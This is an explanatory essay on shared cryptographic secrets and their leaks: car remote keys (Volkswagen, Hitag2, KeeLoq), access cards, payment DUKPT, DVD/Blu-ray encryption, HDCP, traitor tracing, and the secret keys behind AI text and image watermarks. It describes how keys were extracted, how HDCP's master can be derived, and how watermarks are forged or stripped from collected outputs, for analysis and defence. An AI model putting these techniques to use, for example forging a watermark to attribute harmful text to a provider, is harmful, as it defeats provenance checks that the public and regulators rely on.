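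The oldest generation of Volkswagen's remotes used no cryptographic key and relied on a secret method of scrambling the signal. The next two generations used a cipher with an effective key strength of about 92 bits, and each had a single key for all its cars and remotes worldwide. The fourth, which appeared around 2009, used a better cipher with a 128-bit key, and the researchers knew of no practical attack on it. But Volkswagen, which had now improved the cipher twice in two decades, still used one key for every car, so the team could open an Audi Q3 from the 2016 model year.

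A thief with the right cryptographic key needs to intercept only one press of the owner's remote, which he can do from up to 100 metres away. Decrypting that signal reveals the remote's identity number and its current count, so he can lock and unlock the car as often as he likes. The researchers built a device for about $40 that could record signals and imitate a remote. The immediate risk was theft from the car, because the device could not start the engine. Volkswagen kept remote locking separate from the immobiliser, the chip in the key that permits the engine to start.

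The group sold roughly 100 million cars between 2002 and 2015. Reports often give that figure as the number of cars affected, but some of them used other systems. The researchers had strong indications that the vast majority were vulnerable, but they could not test every model and year.

An owner is unlikely to notice the attack. If the thief sends one signal, the owner's remote fails on the first press and works on the second. The counts then agree again and no trace remains. In the newest of the four generations, two or more false signals could make the car block the owner's remote, which might help an owner in a dispute with an insurer. But the remote can also fall out of sync with the car if someone, such as a child playing with the keys, presses it more than 250 times out of range. Garcia and colleagues suggest their findings could explain some unsolved insurance cases in which thieves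 emptied cars that the owners said they had locked.

To repair an existing car, Volkswagen would have to update or replace both the control unit and the owner's keys. The researchers thought this unlikely in the short term, given the cost and the testing that car electronics require. They advised owners to stop using the remote and lock the door with the metal key, though they admitted this was impractical. Volkswagen told them that its latest system, found in cars such as the Golf 7, used individual cryptographic keys. The researchers did not examine that system.

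The same study also broke Hitag2, a system in cars from Opel, Renault, Ford and others that had a weak cipher but apparently no worldwide key. By exploiting flaws in the cipher, the team could find the key of one remote from four to eight intercepted signals in a few minutes on a laptop. For a single car, this is not much harder than the attack on Volkswagen, but it has to be repeated for each remote. A better cipher would also have stopped the attack on Hitag2, though it did not protect Volkswagen.

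### A hidden key in MIFARE-compatible cards

Sometimes the shared secret belongs to the chip's maker and the building's operator doesn't know it exists. The security company Quarkslab (2024) found a hidden key in the FM11RF08S, a chip from the Chinese manufacturer Fudan. The chip is compatible with MIFARE Classic, an old and thoroughly broken card design that many transport and door systems still use. Anyone who knows the hidden key and has access to a card for a few minutes can recover all the operator's keys on it, "even when fully diversified" (different for each card). Quarkslab also found a second hidden key and, in September 2024, a third that was specific to another Fudan model.

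Even if an operator gave every card its own key and kept the master key in a guarded building, a thief who borrowed a card could use the hidden key to copy it. Changing the cards' keys would not help, because the hidden key exposes the new ones in the same way. However, the thief has to get close to every card he wants to copy, unlike someone who holds a KeeLoq manufacturer key.

### Master keys in readers

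KeeLoq and iCLASS Standard gave each remote or card its own key, but an attacker who opened one reader in either system got the master key from which all the others were derived. Separate keys do not help when every reader holds the master key, because an attacker will take apart a reader instead of a card.

| System | Shared secret and where it sat | What extraction took | What it opened | Repair |
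|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeeLoq | Manufacturer key, in every receiver | About 10,000 power traces, later one | Any of the maker's remotes, after at most two intercepted messages | New keys for receivers and remotes |
| iCLASS Standard | Worldwide master key, in every reader | One readout from second-hand readers, or an attack on a card | Copies of any Standard card | A key for each site, though the first Elite version was weak |
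| iCLASS SE | Standard keys, in secure elements and configuration cards | Seven years of research | Forged cards and changes to readers | Free move to a key for each customer, locked reader settings |
| Volkswagen | One key per generation, in every car and remote | Copying a control unit's firmware | Any car of that generation, after one intercepted signal | Individual keys in new models, according to VW |
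| Fudan cards | Hidden key, in every card of the type | Laboratory study of the cards | All keys on a card within reach | Different cards |

Diversification removes a larger share of the shared key's copies in some systems than in others. In the office with 5,000 cards and 200 readers, it removes 96% of them. A house with a KeeLoq garage door may have two remotes and one receiver, so diversification there removes only two-thirds. Neither reduction helps much if anyone can buy a reader or receiver that holds the key.

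A card reader or remote receiver needs the master key only if it has to recognise cards or remotes whose keys it doesn't already store. KeeLoq receivers do, because their owners can add any remote by pressing a button. A car usually has only two or three remotes, all known at the factory, so the manufacturer can store their keys in the car and leave the master key out. A thief who buys the car's control unit from a scrapyard then learns only the keys to that scrapped car. The drawback is that an owner who loses a remote has to visit a dealer who can add a new key.

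## How separate keys, revocation and tracing limit the damage

A car maker can leave the master key out of its cars because each car has only a few remotes. Payment processors and film studios have a harder job because each company has to deal with millions of devices in other people's hands. These two industries developed most of the known ways to give devices different keys, identify a device whose keys have leaked, and cut it off.

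### One key per transaction

Visa invented DUKPT, short for derived unique key per transaction, in the late 1980s. Its main use is to protect a customer's PIN between the shop and the payment processor. Under the older method each terminal had its own master key, and the processor kept a table with an entry for every terminal. DUKPT replaces the table with a single base key, from which the processor can compute all the others. It works like this:

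1. Whoever prepares the terminals derives an initial key from the base key and the terminal's serial number, and loads it into the terminal.
2. The terminal derives a set of future keys from the initial key and then erases the initial key.
3. For each payment, the terminal encrypts the PIN with a key derived from one of the future keys. It sends the result along with its serial number and a transaction count.
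4. The terminal derives any further keys it will need and erases the one it has just used.
5. The processor recomputes the same key from the base key, the serial number and the count.

A terminal stores at most 21 future keys at a time. This is enough for more than a million payments because the terminal can derive new keys from an old one before erasing it.

All the derivations are one-way. A thief who learns the key for one payment can read only that payment. If he copies the terminal's whole memory, he gets its future keys, so he can read its later payments and imitate it. He can't read encrypted PINs he recorded earlier, because the terminal has erased those keys, and he learns nothing about other terminals. Separate keys like these would have stopped the German refund attack.

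A thief who stole the base key could decrypt every PIN from every terminal under it, including those in traffic he recorded years before, because serial numbers and counts travel unencrypted. DUKPT's designers originally called it the "super-secret key". Normally only the processor and the company that loads the terminals have it, and they usually keep it in a hardware security module. That still leaves the risk of a leak like Postbank's, where somebody printed the master key. The older method was safer in one respect, because a thief had to steal a large table to get every terminal's key. Processors can limit the loss by using several base keys, and one common numbering scheme allows about half a million terminals for each.

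### Checking without a secret

An endpoint that only has to check where something came from can use a public key, as the office's door readers do, and hold no secret. If the Philips Hue lamps had checked their firmware this way, power analysis of a lamp would have recovered a key that did not need to be secret. The lamp would still have to protect the public key from being overwritten, because an attacker who replaced it with their own could make the lamp accept their firmware. But they would have to replace the key in each lamp separately, since changing it in one does not affect the others.

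The owner still has to guard its signing key, because anyone who steals it can sign anything and every endpoint will accept it. A theft also puts the owner's earlier signatures in doubt, because an endpoint can't tell a genuine old signature from a backdated forgery unless an independent service recorded when the signature was made.

Organisations usually prepare for this by using two levels of keys. They keep a root key offline and use it only to certify working keys, which they use for daily signing. If a working key leaks, the organisation revokes its certificate and certifies a new key, and the endpoints still trust the same root. If the root key leaks, every endpoint needs a new public key, and the organisation has to deliver it by a route that doesn't depend on the old root key.

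None of this helps a film player much, because a player needs a working secret to decrypt the film, and anyone who wants to copy the film can buy both the disc and a player.

### One disc for every player

A DVD has to play in machines from hundreds of makers, without an internet connection. The Content Scrambling System (CSS), the DVD's encryption scheme, therefore stored many encrypted copies of each film's 40-bit disc key on the disc. According to Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, the disc key was encrypted under 409 player keys, one for each manufacturer. A player used its own key to decrypt the matching copy, then used the disc key to open the film.

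Any one of the 409 player keys opened every DVD. Xing, a licensed maker, sold a software player, and hackers reverse-engineered it to find its key. By 1999 anyone could copy DVDs with DeCSS, an easy-to-use program that came out of this work.

The studios could have left Xing's entry off later discs, but then Xing players could not have played new films. The encryption was also too weak for this to help. Each disc carried the disc key encrypted with itself, so an attacker could check whether a guess was correct. Frank Stevenson found a way to recover the disc key in about 2^25 (34 million) steps without any player key.

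If every player had its own key, the studios could cut off one player without affecting the rest. But each disc would need an entry for every player. With 2^30 players, a little over a billion, and 16 bytes per entry, the list would take up 17 gigabytes, not counting the film.

### Revocation with a key tree

Broadcast encryption sends one message to a huge audience so that only a chosen part of that audience can decrypt it. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*, by Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, gives two methods that suit players that are never online. Such a player has only the keys installed at the factory and the data on the disc it is playing.

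Eight players can be arranged as the bottom row of a tree. Players 1 and 2 form a pair, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. The first two pairs form a group of four, as do the last two, and the two groups of four make up the whole tree. That gives 15 groups, counting each single player as a group of one. In the first method, called complete subtree, each group has its own random key, and each player stores the keys of all the groups it belongs to. Player 3 stores four keys: its own and those of pair 3–4, group 1–4 and the whole tree.

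As long as nobody has leaked anything, a disc needs only one entry, the disc key encrypted under the whole tree's key. Now suppose that someone extracts and publishes player 3's four keys. The studio stops using all four, and new discs carry three entries instead of one:

| Entry encrypted under the key of | Players that can open it |
|---|---|
| Group 5–8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Pair 1–2 | 1, 2 |
| Player 4 | 4 |

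Every player except number 3 can open exactly one of these entries, and nobody has had to update or replace anything. If player 6's keys leak as well, the disc needs four entries, for pair 1–2, player 4, player 5 and pair 7–8. Pooling the keys from players 3 and 6 doesn't help, because none of them opens any of the four entries.

The second method, subset difference, adds keys for groups with a piece missing, such as "everyone except player 3". One entry is then enough to shut out player 3. But each player now belongs to 17 groups in the tree of eight, and the number grows in proportion to the number of players. In a large tree, each player would have far too many keys to store.

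Naor and colleagues solved this by letting players compute the keys they need. Each branching point of the tree has a random starting label. A one-way function turns a label into three new values: labels for the left and right branches below, and a key for "everyone under the starting point except those under the current point". Anyone with a label can work downwards from it but not upwards. The key for "everyone except player 3" comes from the label at player 3's place, computed down from the starting label at the top of the tree.

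Each player gets the labels of the branches that hang off its own path. Of the top-level labels, player 1 receives those for group 5–8, pair 3–4 and player 2. It can work down from pair 3–4 to player 3 and compute the key for everyone except player 3. Player 3 can't compute that key, because it receives the labels for group 5–8, pair 1–2 and player 4, and none of these is above it in the tree. Each player stores seven values, from which it can get the keys of all 17 groups it belongs to.

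N is the number of players, r is the number revoked, and logarithms are to base 2. The last two columns use N = 2^30 and r = 1,024, with 16 bytes per entry.

| Method | Entries on the disc | Keys or labels per player | Space on the disc | Stored per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key for each player | N − r | 1 | 17 GB | 1 |
| Complete subtree | at most r·log(N/r) | log N + 1 | at most 328 kB | 31 |
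| Subset difference | at most 2r − 1 | ½(log N)² + ½ log N + 1 | at most 33 kB | 466 |

In simulations with random revocations, subset difference needed about 1.25 entries per revoked player, well below its maximum.

Naor and colleagues compared subset difference with the scheme then used for DVD Audio discs, which set aside 3 MB for revocation data. That scheme could revoke about 10,000 devices, while subset difference could revoke 250,000 in the same space, partly because it could revoke all of a manufacturer's devices with very few entries. The older scheme also drew each device's keys from a common table, so revoking some devices carried a small chance of disabling a device that should have kept working.

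### What happened to AACS

AACS, the encryption scheme for HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, used subset difference. Its tree had 31 levels, but the method ran only on the lowest 22, according to a message quoted in Financial Cryptography (2007). This made 512 separate trees, of which only one seemed to be in use at the time. Each player had 253 keys, according to a reader's comment on CITP's *AACS* (2007), part of a blog series from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The formula gives 254 for 22 levels, but AACS did not need the key for a tree with nobody revoked, because every tree had one permanently empty place that counted as revoked.

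As a result, early discs all relied on the key for "everyone except the empty place", which every player in the tree could compute. In early 2007, a Doom9 web forum member using the name Arnezami extracted a value derived from this key, called a processing key, from a player program. According to Freedom to Tinker's *AACS*, Arnezami said the processing key would decrypt every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc existing at the time. Although players had different sets of keys, the key for a large group is still a shared secret as long as the group stays the same.

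Unlike CSS, AACS could recover from a leaked key. In April 2007 its administrators announced that they had revoked the keys of two computer programs, PowerDVD and WinDVD. Owners of these programs had to install an update with new keys before they could watch new discs, and those discs needed a different processing key. On 23 May somebody posted that key too, in a comment on the Freedom to Tinker blog.

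Technology Liberation Front's *Felten on DRM and Security through Obscurity* (2007) quotes Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten's prediction that attackers would take apart each update to get the new keys. If the update changed only the keys, attackers could repeat their earlier analysis, so the programmers would have to restructure the software as well. Rotation protects new discs for about as long as attackers need to extract the next key, and keys are hard to hide in a program that runs on the attacker's own computer.

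### Forty devices that gave away the master

In the complete-subtree method, the group keys are random and independent, so thieves with a thousand revoked players still can't work out the key of a group that contains none of them. Other schemes use a simple formula to compute every device's keys from one master secret. This saves storage and computation, but thieves who combine enough device keys may be able to work out the master secret.

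HDCP, a scheme from Intel, encrypts video sent from a player to a television. Makers wanted it to cost almost nothing, and its designers aimed to fit it into fewer than 10,000 logic gates. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues describe the resulting design in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*. Each device has a public list of 40 digits, twenty ones and twenty zeros, and a private list of 40 large numbers. When a player connects to a television, they exchange public lists. The player adds up its private numbers in the twenty positions where the television's public list has a one, and the television does the same with the player's list. Both keep only the last 56 bits of the total, which gives them the same key without sending it.

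The totals agree because the licensing authority computed every private list from one secret table, S, with 40 rows and 40 columns:

private list = S × public list

The table is symmetric, meaning the entry in row 3, column 7 equals the one in row 7, column 3. The sum is therefore the same whichever of the two devices does the adding.

In a miniature version with two positions, a device with the public list (1, 0) would hold the first column of the table as its private list, and a device with (0, 1) would hold the second. Their owners could combine the two columns to get the authority's whole secret. In the real system, each private list is a sum of twenty columns, so the attacker has to solve a set of linear equations, which takes a computer only a few seconds. The attacker needs 40 devices whose public lists are independent, which roughly means that none can be made by adding and subtracting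 the others.

Forty devices picked at random meet this condition about 30% of the time. The chance that a random group includes 40 devices that meet it is 94% for a group of 44 and 99.9% for a group of 50. An attacker can check the public lists before opening any device, because devices give them out freely. He could extract the private lists from 40 devices or 40 video programs, or become a licensee and buy keys from the authority, which sold 10,000 sets for $16,000.

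HDCP had a revocation list, but anyone with the table could compute keys for new devices that were not on it. They could also build a receiver that repeats back whatever public list the player sends and computes the matching private list, and no revocation list can block such a receiver. Crosby and colleagues considered repairing the scheme by having the authority sign each public list. Signing would stop people from inventing new devices, but they could still copy existing ones and listen in on any connection. The researchers estimated that standard cryptography would fit in under 30,000 gates and advised abandoning HDCP.

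They gave this warning in 2001. CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) reported no sign that the warning had changed the film industry's plans. On 14 September 2010, solafide announced in *HDCP Master Key Revealed*, a post on the news site Slashdot, that the master key was apparently public, though nobody had said how it had been obtained. Intel soon confirmed that the key was real and could be used to authenticate a device, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*.

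However well the authority guarded its table, an attacker could still have worked it out from 40 devices. That was far too few for a product sold by the million. A larger table would have raised the number, but each device would have had to store a longer private list. HID's key derivation was worse still, because a single iCLASS card could be enough to work out the master key.

### Finding out who leaked

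A system's owner can revoke a leaked key only if they know which device it came from. If every device has the same key, the key in a pirate decoder can't be traced to its source. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) showed how to give subscribers different keys that all decrypt the same broadcast but can be used to identify a "traitor", meaning a subscriber who leaked a key.

An encyclopedia entry, also called *Tracing traitors*, explains their basic scheme. The broadcaster chooses k, the number of colluding traitors it wants to withstand, and fills a table of ℓ rows and 2k² columns with random keys. Each subscriber gets one randomly chosen key from every row. To send a programme, the broadcaster splits the programme's key into ℓ pieces, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. It encrypts the first piece under every key in the first row, the second under every key in the second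 row, and so on, so each subscriber can decrypt one copy of every piece.

A pirate decoder also needs a key from every row. If k traitors built it, one of them must have supplied at least ℓ/k of its keys. An innocent subscriber will match only about ℓ/(2k²) of them by chance. The broadcaster compares the decoder's keys with each subscriber's and accuses the subscriber with the most matches.

For a million subscribers and up to three traitors, the entry's formulas give about 180 rows and 18 columns. At least one traitor must have supplied 60 or more keys, while an innocent subscriber would match about 10. Each programme needs 3,240 encryptions, far fewer than a million.

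The number of encryptions grows with the fourth power of the number of traitors the broadcaster plans for. Planning for ten instead of three would take about 400,000 encryptions, nearly half as many as encrypting the key separately for every subscriber. If more traitors collude than planned for, each can contribute fewer keys and become harder to identify. In the system built for three, eighteen traitors could supply ten keys each, and many innocent people among a million subscribers would match the decoder about as well by chance. Later schemes are much more efficient, and some can handle any number of colluders.

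Chor and colleagues' comparison is easiest if the investigator can read the keys inside the decoder, but often he can only feed it test messages and watch what comes out. Naor and colleagues use their key tree to trace traitors in that case. The investigator replaces the entries for some groups with random numbers, one group after another, until the decoder stops working. The group whose entry he replaced last contains a traitor. He splits that group in two and tests again, repeating this until he has a single player to revoke or has found a set of entries that the decoder can't open but all honest players can.

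The AACS designers wanted to catch people who ran a decryption service. CITP's *AACS* describes how this might work. The attacker keeps a player's keys secret and runs a website where others upload the key data from their discs and receive the film's key. The authority can upload false data that only half of all players could open. Either a correct or an incorrect answer rules out half the suspects, so about 31 such tests would single out one player in a tree with 31 levels. A site with keys from several players might answer only if all of them work, but the authority can still find those keys one at a time.

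Readers of the blog soon thought of ways around this. The site's owner could buy a few discs and answer only requests whose revocation data matched a genuine disc, so the false data would never get a reply. He could also restrict the service to people he trusts. Naor and colleagues' method assumes that the investigator can reset the decoder after each test, so that it can't detect the testing and shut down. That is reasonable for a box or program the investigator holds, but a website can keep a record of every request. Even a successful trace identifies only a player, which somebody may have bought with cash.

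### Where revocation falls short

Revocation has to reach the endpoint that does the checking. The film industry put current revocation data on each new disc, so a customer who wanted the film couldn't avoid the data. A KeeLoq garage door receiver gets no such updates, so it will go on accepting a cloned remote until somebody updates it in person. Where endpoints do have a connection, certificates that expire after a day or so are often better than a list of revoked ones. The owner stops renewing a compromised device's certificate, and verifiers reject it once it expires, even if they never received notice of the compromise. This requires the verifier to have a reliable clock and the device to connect regularly to renew its certificate.

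Revoking a player's keys also does nothing for discs already sold, which can't be re-encrypted. CITP's *AACS* series points out that revocation can therefore backfire. An attacker who has one player's keys might use them to publish the keys of a few films each week, while keeping the player's keys secret so that the authority can't revoke them. If the authority identifies and revokes them anyway, he no longer has a reason to keep them secret and may publish them, which would let people decrypt every older disc. The authority may do better not to revoke them, and the attacker can then publish film keys at a rate just below the one that would trigger revocation. One reader objected that studios earn most of a film's revenue in its first few weeks, so they would give up the old discs to protect new ones. The argument against revocation is stronger for data that keeps its value, such as medical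 records.

Some leaked keys can't be traced to their source. A published film key fits every copy of that film and could have come from any player. The AACS processing key was nearly as hard to trace. *AACS and Processing Key* (Metzger, 2007) quotes a message in which the cryptographer Hal Finney noted that such a key gives little information about which device was cracked. The AACS authority knew what to revoke in 2007 because the attackers had discussed their work openly and named the programs. If the key had come from an unnamed hardware player, the authority would apparently have had no way to tell what to revoke, according to the message in Financial Cryptography.

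If the owner replaces a leaked key by sending out a new key encrypted under the old one, anyone who has the old key can read the new one. To prevent this, each device needs a second secret that the leak did not expose, or the owner has to deliver the new key some other way, such as in a new card. The owner also usually has to accept both keys for a while, because some endpoints are switched off or out of reach, and the thief's copy still works during that time.

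How much disruption revoking a key causes depends mostly on how many honest users had the same key as the thief. Revoking one Blu-ray player adds a few bytes to each disc, and its owner needs a new player. When PowerDVD and WinDVD were revoked, every customer had to update, which was bearable because software is easy to replace. If the same flaw exposes the keys of every hardware player of one model, the authority can still revoke them all, but thousands of people's players will stop working with new films.

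## Secret keys behind AI watermarks

A watermark key is the secret that determines the hidden pattern a generator embeds in a text or image and a detector looks for. Unlike a film player's keys, it can stay on a few guarded servers. But everything the generator produces contains the pattern, so anyone can collect that output and study it.

The EU has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of around 190 signatories to the EU's code of practice on marking it. Watermarks are now spreading to products that millions of people use.

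### How a key marks a text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The scheme introduced by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, uses a key to tilt that choice:

1. A program combines the secret key with the preceding token or tokens and feeds the result to a random-number generator.
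2. The random numbers sort the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a "red" list with the rest.
3. The program raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would.
4. The preceding tokens are different at the next step, so the program draws up new lists.

When several words would do equally well, the model usually picks a green one, but if only one will do, the model writes it whatever its colour. In an example from Anthropic, the text "2 + 2 =" leaves no real choice of next word for a watermark to influence.

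The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the lists at each position and counts how many tokens are green. In a text of T tokens without a watermark, about γT would be green by chance. If the detector finds s green tokens, the score is

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The score z is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds chance. Suppose that a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step (γ = 0.25) and the detector finds 90 green tokens in a text of 200. Chance would give about 50, and the standard deviation is √37.5, or about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. Ordinary text would score that high less than once in a billion times. Watermarks work poorly on short passages, because a 20-token sentence with the same share of green tokens scores only 2.1, which ordinary text reaches about four times in a hundred. With the wrong key, the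 detector would generate unrelated green lists, find about 50 green tokens in the longer text and report a score near zero.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Here too, a key and the preceding words influence which word is chosen, but they only replace the random number that would otherwise have picked it, so no word becomes more likely overall. OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October 2026. It uses a secret key to influence word choice, and its detector needs only the text and the key, according to Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*. In all three methods, the detector repeats the generator's calculation, so both must have the same key.

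### Who needs the key

The key affects every token, so the servers that generate text must be able to use it. Those servers may belong to more than one company. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry among the services where Claude models watermark their text. It doesn't specify whether each company's servers hold a copy of the key.

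Detectors also need the secret key, but a provider can run the detector on its own servers and return only a verdict. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes detection through the company's own Gemini, Search and Chrome. Anthropic offers text detection to eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and OpenAI is starting with approved researchers and expert organisations. A downloadable detector that runs offline would contain the key, as every KeeLoq receiver contains the manufacturer key, and somebody would eventually extract it.

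Watermarks are harder to protect in open models, which people download and run on their own computers. Google has released SynthID Text as open-source code that runs inside a developer's own text-generation program. A developer who picks a new key shares no secret with anyone else. But if a company released an open model with a preset key, everyone who downloaded the model would have the key and could also delete the watermarking step.

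Someone with a copy of the key can do three things:

- **Test:** They can check any text for the mark without asking the provider.
- **Forge:** They can have another model write harmful text with the provider's mark in it, and the provider's own detector will attribute the text to the provider.
- **Strip:** They can see which words count towards the score, which makes it easier to get a text below the detection threshold.

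A stolen watermark key makes the watermark worthless as evidence, both for people who want to show that a model wrote something and for a provider that wants to show its model didn't. The key tells the thief little about the provider's customers. According to Anthropic, neither its watermark nor its key contains anything that identifies a user, an organisation or a chat.

Keeping the key secret protects against only some kinds of tampering. OpenAI found that replacing 10% of a text's words with synonyms reduced detection from about 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 17%, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI маркуватиме згенерований текст водяними знаками через вимоги ЄС*. Neither edit requires the key. A forger can also insert a "not" into a genuine watermarked answer, which reverses its meaning but leaves the mark in place. This is easier when the watermark is designed to survive more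 editing.

### Learning the pattern without a break-in

An attacker can learn a watermark's pattern just by using the service, without breaking into a server or taking apart a detector to extract the key. He collects many of the service's answers, looks for tokens that follow certain other tokens more often than they should, and trains his own model to reproduce those patterns. Similarly, the researchers in Germany got a terminal to accept their messages without learning its key. Moving the key into a hardware security module would not stop the attacker, because the answers contain the traces he needs.

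*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) measured how many answers this takes. A forgery counted as a success only if the provider's model would have refused to write the text because it was harmful, and the detector accepted it as the provider's. With 100 watermarked samples or fewer, attackers succeeded in at most 9% of attempts. With 10,000 samples, an attacker with the same model as the provider succeeded 79% of the time, and one with a weaker model succeeded 63% of the time. When the text did not have to be harmful, success rates reached 100%.

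Ten thousand answers is a small number for a commercial chatbot. However, the experiments used fairly small models and variants of the green-list scheme, not SynthID-Text or textGrain, so the success rates may not apply to the products now in use.

### Fixed patterns in images

For images, the concern goes back to a 2024 study by Yang, Ci and colleagues, *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* Some image watermarks add nearly the same faint pattern to every picture. If an attacker averages many such pictures, the scenes blur into an even grey while the pattern stays. With 5,000 unrelated pictures, random differences between them shrink by a factor of about 70, the square root of 5,000. The attacker can then add the recovered pattern to a picture that the generator never made.

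Aremu and colleagues tried this attack on Tree-Ring, a watermark that hides rings in the random noise an image generator starts from. Forgeries passed a single-key detector every time, whether the attacker had averaged five images or 5,000, though the ones made from five looked visibly poor. Other researchers have since forged Tree-Ring marks from a single watermarked image.

In April 2026 a software developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed that SynthID's image watermark had a similar weakness, because its pattern was identical in all images from a given Gemini model. The evidence was about 200 Gemini images in which the same faint pattern recurred, according to AI Directory's *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened*. The developer also published code said to weaken the mark or add it to other images. Google denied the claim and said the tool could not reliably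 remove SynthID. Weatherbed's *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* reported both sides but did not test the tool, and no independent test seems to have settled the dispute.

The developer claimed to have recovered the pattern from ordinary outputs, without a leaked key or a break-in at Google. If he is right, the pattern works as well as a shared secret for forging the watermark, and Google publishes another copy of it with every image. Only models that use that pattern would be affected, and an attacker would have to collect new images for a model with a different one.

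SynthID has remained useful since then. In the summer of 2026 it identified a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell as a hoax, even though people had taken screenshots of it and shared it across several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. This is weak evidence against Aloshdenny's claim, since there is no sign that anyone had tried to remove the mark. The case also suggests a motive for forging one. If people accept SynthID as proof that a picture is fake, someone who can add the mark to a genuine photograph can discredit it.

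### Whether companies share a key

For text, the companies seem to have separate keys. Anthropic says its key can't identify another company's text, because even if that company's AI used watermarking, it would have a different key. OpenAI uses a different method. A thief who stole Anthropic's key could therefore forge Claude's mark but not Google's or OpenAI's.

It is less clear for images. In May, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would add SynthID to its images through a partnership with Google, and in July it extended this to audio. OpenAI's public checking tool looks for SynthID marks from OpenAI and, according to the page that hosts it, will find the company's signals only in images made with OpenAI's own tools. The two companies' marks must therefore differ somehow. They might use separate keys, or the same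 key with a different hidden message for each company. OpenAI hasn't published which, or whether Google also holds the key to OpenAI's marks. If they use one key, a leak at either company would probably expose both companies' marks.

OpenAI also wants to help make verification work across platforms, which could create more copies of the secret keys. If five companies gave each other their keys, there would be 25 copies instead of five, and the most careless company could expose everyone's watermark. The companies can avoid this by sending a file to each company's detector and sharing only the results.

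### Choosing a key at random

Aremu and colleagues propose a defence against pattern learning that works with existing watermarks. The provider keeps several keys, say four, and picks one at random for each request. The detector tests the text with all four and accepts it as genuine only if it finds a mark for exactly one. An attacker who collects answers without knowing which key was used for each will learn a mixture of the four patterns, so the detector will often find marks for two or more keys in his forgeries.

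The researchers tested this on four variants of the green-list scheme, using two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and RealHarmfulQ. Soft and Hard both base their lists on the previous token, but Hard forbids red tokens altogether. SelfHash uses a longer stretch of text that includes the token being considered. Unigram uses the same list throughout. The table shows the share of attempts that produced harmful text the detector accepted.

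| Watermark | AdvBench, one key | AdvBench, four keys | RealHarmfulQ, one key | RealHarmfulQ, four keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfHash | 75% | 26% | 67% | 23% |
| Soft | 80% | 23% | 75% | 20% |
| Hard | 87% | 15% | 85% | 18% |
| Unigram | 77% | 16% | 64% | 16% |

When the provider also picked at random among the four variants, the forgery rate fell to 9% and 13%. In a separate test of Tree-Ring on images, it fell from 100% to 2%.

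There is also a theoretical limit. Suppose a forged text sets off each of r keys with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it sets off exactly one is

r·p·(1 − p)^(r − 1)

The forger does best when p = 1/r, which gives a success rate of (1 − 1/r)^(r − 1). For four keys that is 42%, however many samples he has collected. Adding more keys lowers this limit, but never below about 37%. The measured rates are lower because the forgers in the experiments did not reach the best value of p.

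The limit no longer applies if the attacker can sort his samples by key. One attacker's success rate rose to 65% when he was given samples labelled with the key that had made them. With 5,000 samples per key, attackers who had to sort unlabelled samples themselves reached 62% against Unigram. Against SelfHash, they reached 45% if they knew the watermark's settings, but no more than 1% if they didn't. By Kerckhoffs's principle, a provider should plan for the 45% success rate. Settings tend to become public, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, according to Finance.ua.

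The defence makes detection only slightly less sensitive. Testing four keys gives ordinary text four chances to look watermarked, so the detector has to set a higher threshold for each key. It therefore missed up to 3% of genuine watermarked text, where the single-key detector missed none. Each added key also makes testing take longer. The delay is trivial for text but not for Tree-Ring, whose detector must run the image generator backwards. A more awkward problem is that an honest user who pastes together parts of several answers can also produce text that matches two keys. The researchers therefore recommend that a provider treat such a match as a reason for review, not as proof of forgery.

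Extra keys offer no protection against extraction, because a thief who steals one of the four can write text that matches only that key's watermark, and the detector will accept it.

*Constitution-Guided Watermarking*, published in October 2026, extends the idea in Aremu, Poppi and Lukas (2026). Its system adjusts the watermark to the request, for example by making it stronger where misuse is likely and leaving it out where a user only wants a text edited. A small model reads each request and chooses the rule that applies, and the provider can keep a separate set of random keys for each rule. Only a trusted component handles the keys, so neither the small model nor the system's logs contain them. However, the main experiments used one fixed key, so they don't show how well combining these rules with multiple keys resists forgery.

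### Detectors without a secret

All of these schemes still require a secret in the detector. Publicly detectable watermarks remove it by using public-key signatures, as the office's door readers do. In one type, the model writes an opening passage, signs it with a private key, and hides the signature in the text that follows. To hide each bit of the signature, the model chooses the next few words so that a public formula turns them into that bit. Anyone can use the formula to recover the signature and then check it against the opening passage with the provider's public key.

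However, the text must then carry a whole signature. A common type is 512 bits long, so a generator that hid one bit in every four words would need about 2,000 words. The green-list detector in the earlier example could identify a watermark with near certainty after 200 tokens. An edit that flips a single bit can also invalidate the signature. Spare bits can correct such errors, but they require even more text. Simple answers and computer code offer few choices of words, so they may have no room for a signature.

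A public detector also helps people who want to remove the watermark, because they can keep editing and checking until it is gone. This is equally true of a public hosted detector, even though its key stays on the server. OpenAI's image checker is open to the public, and since July 2026 developers have been able to use the company's verification service from their own programs.

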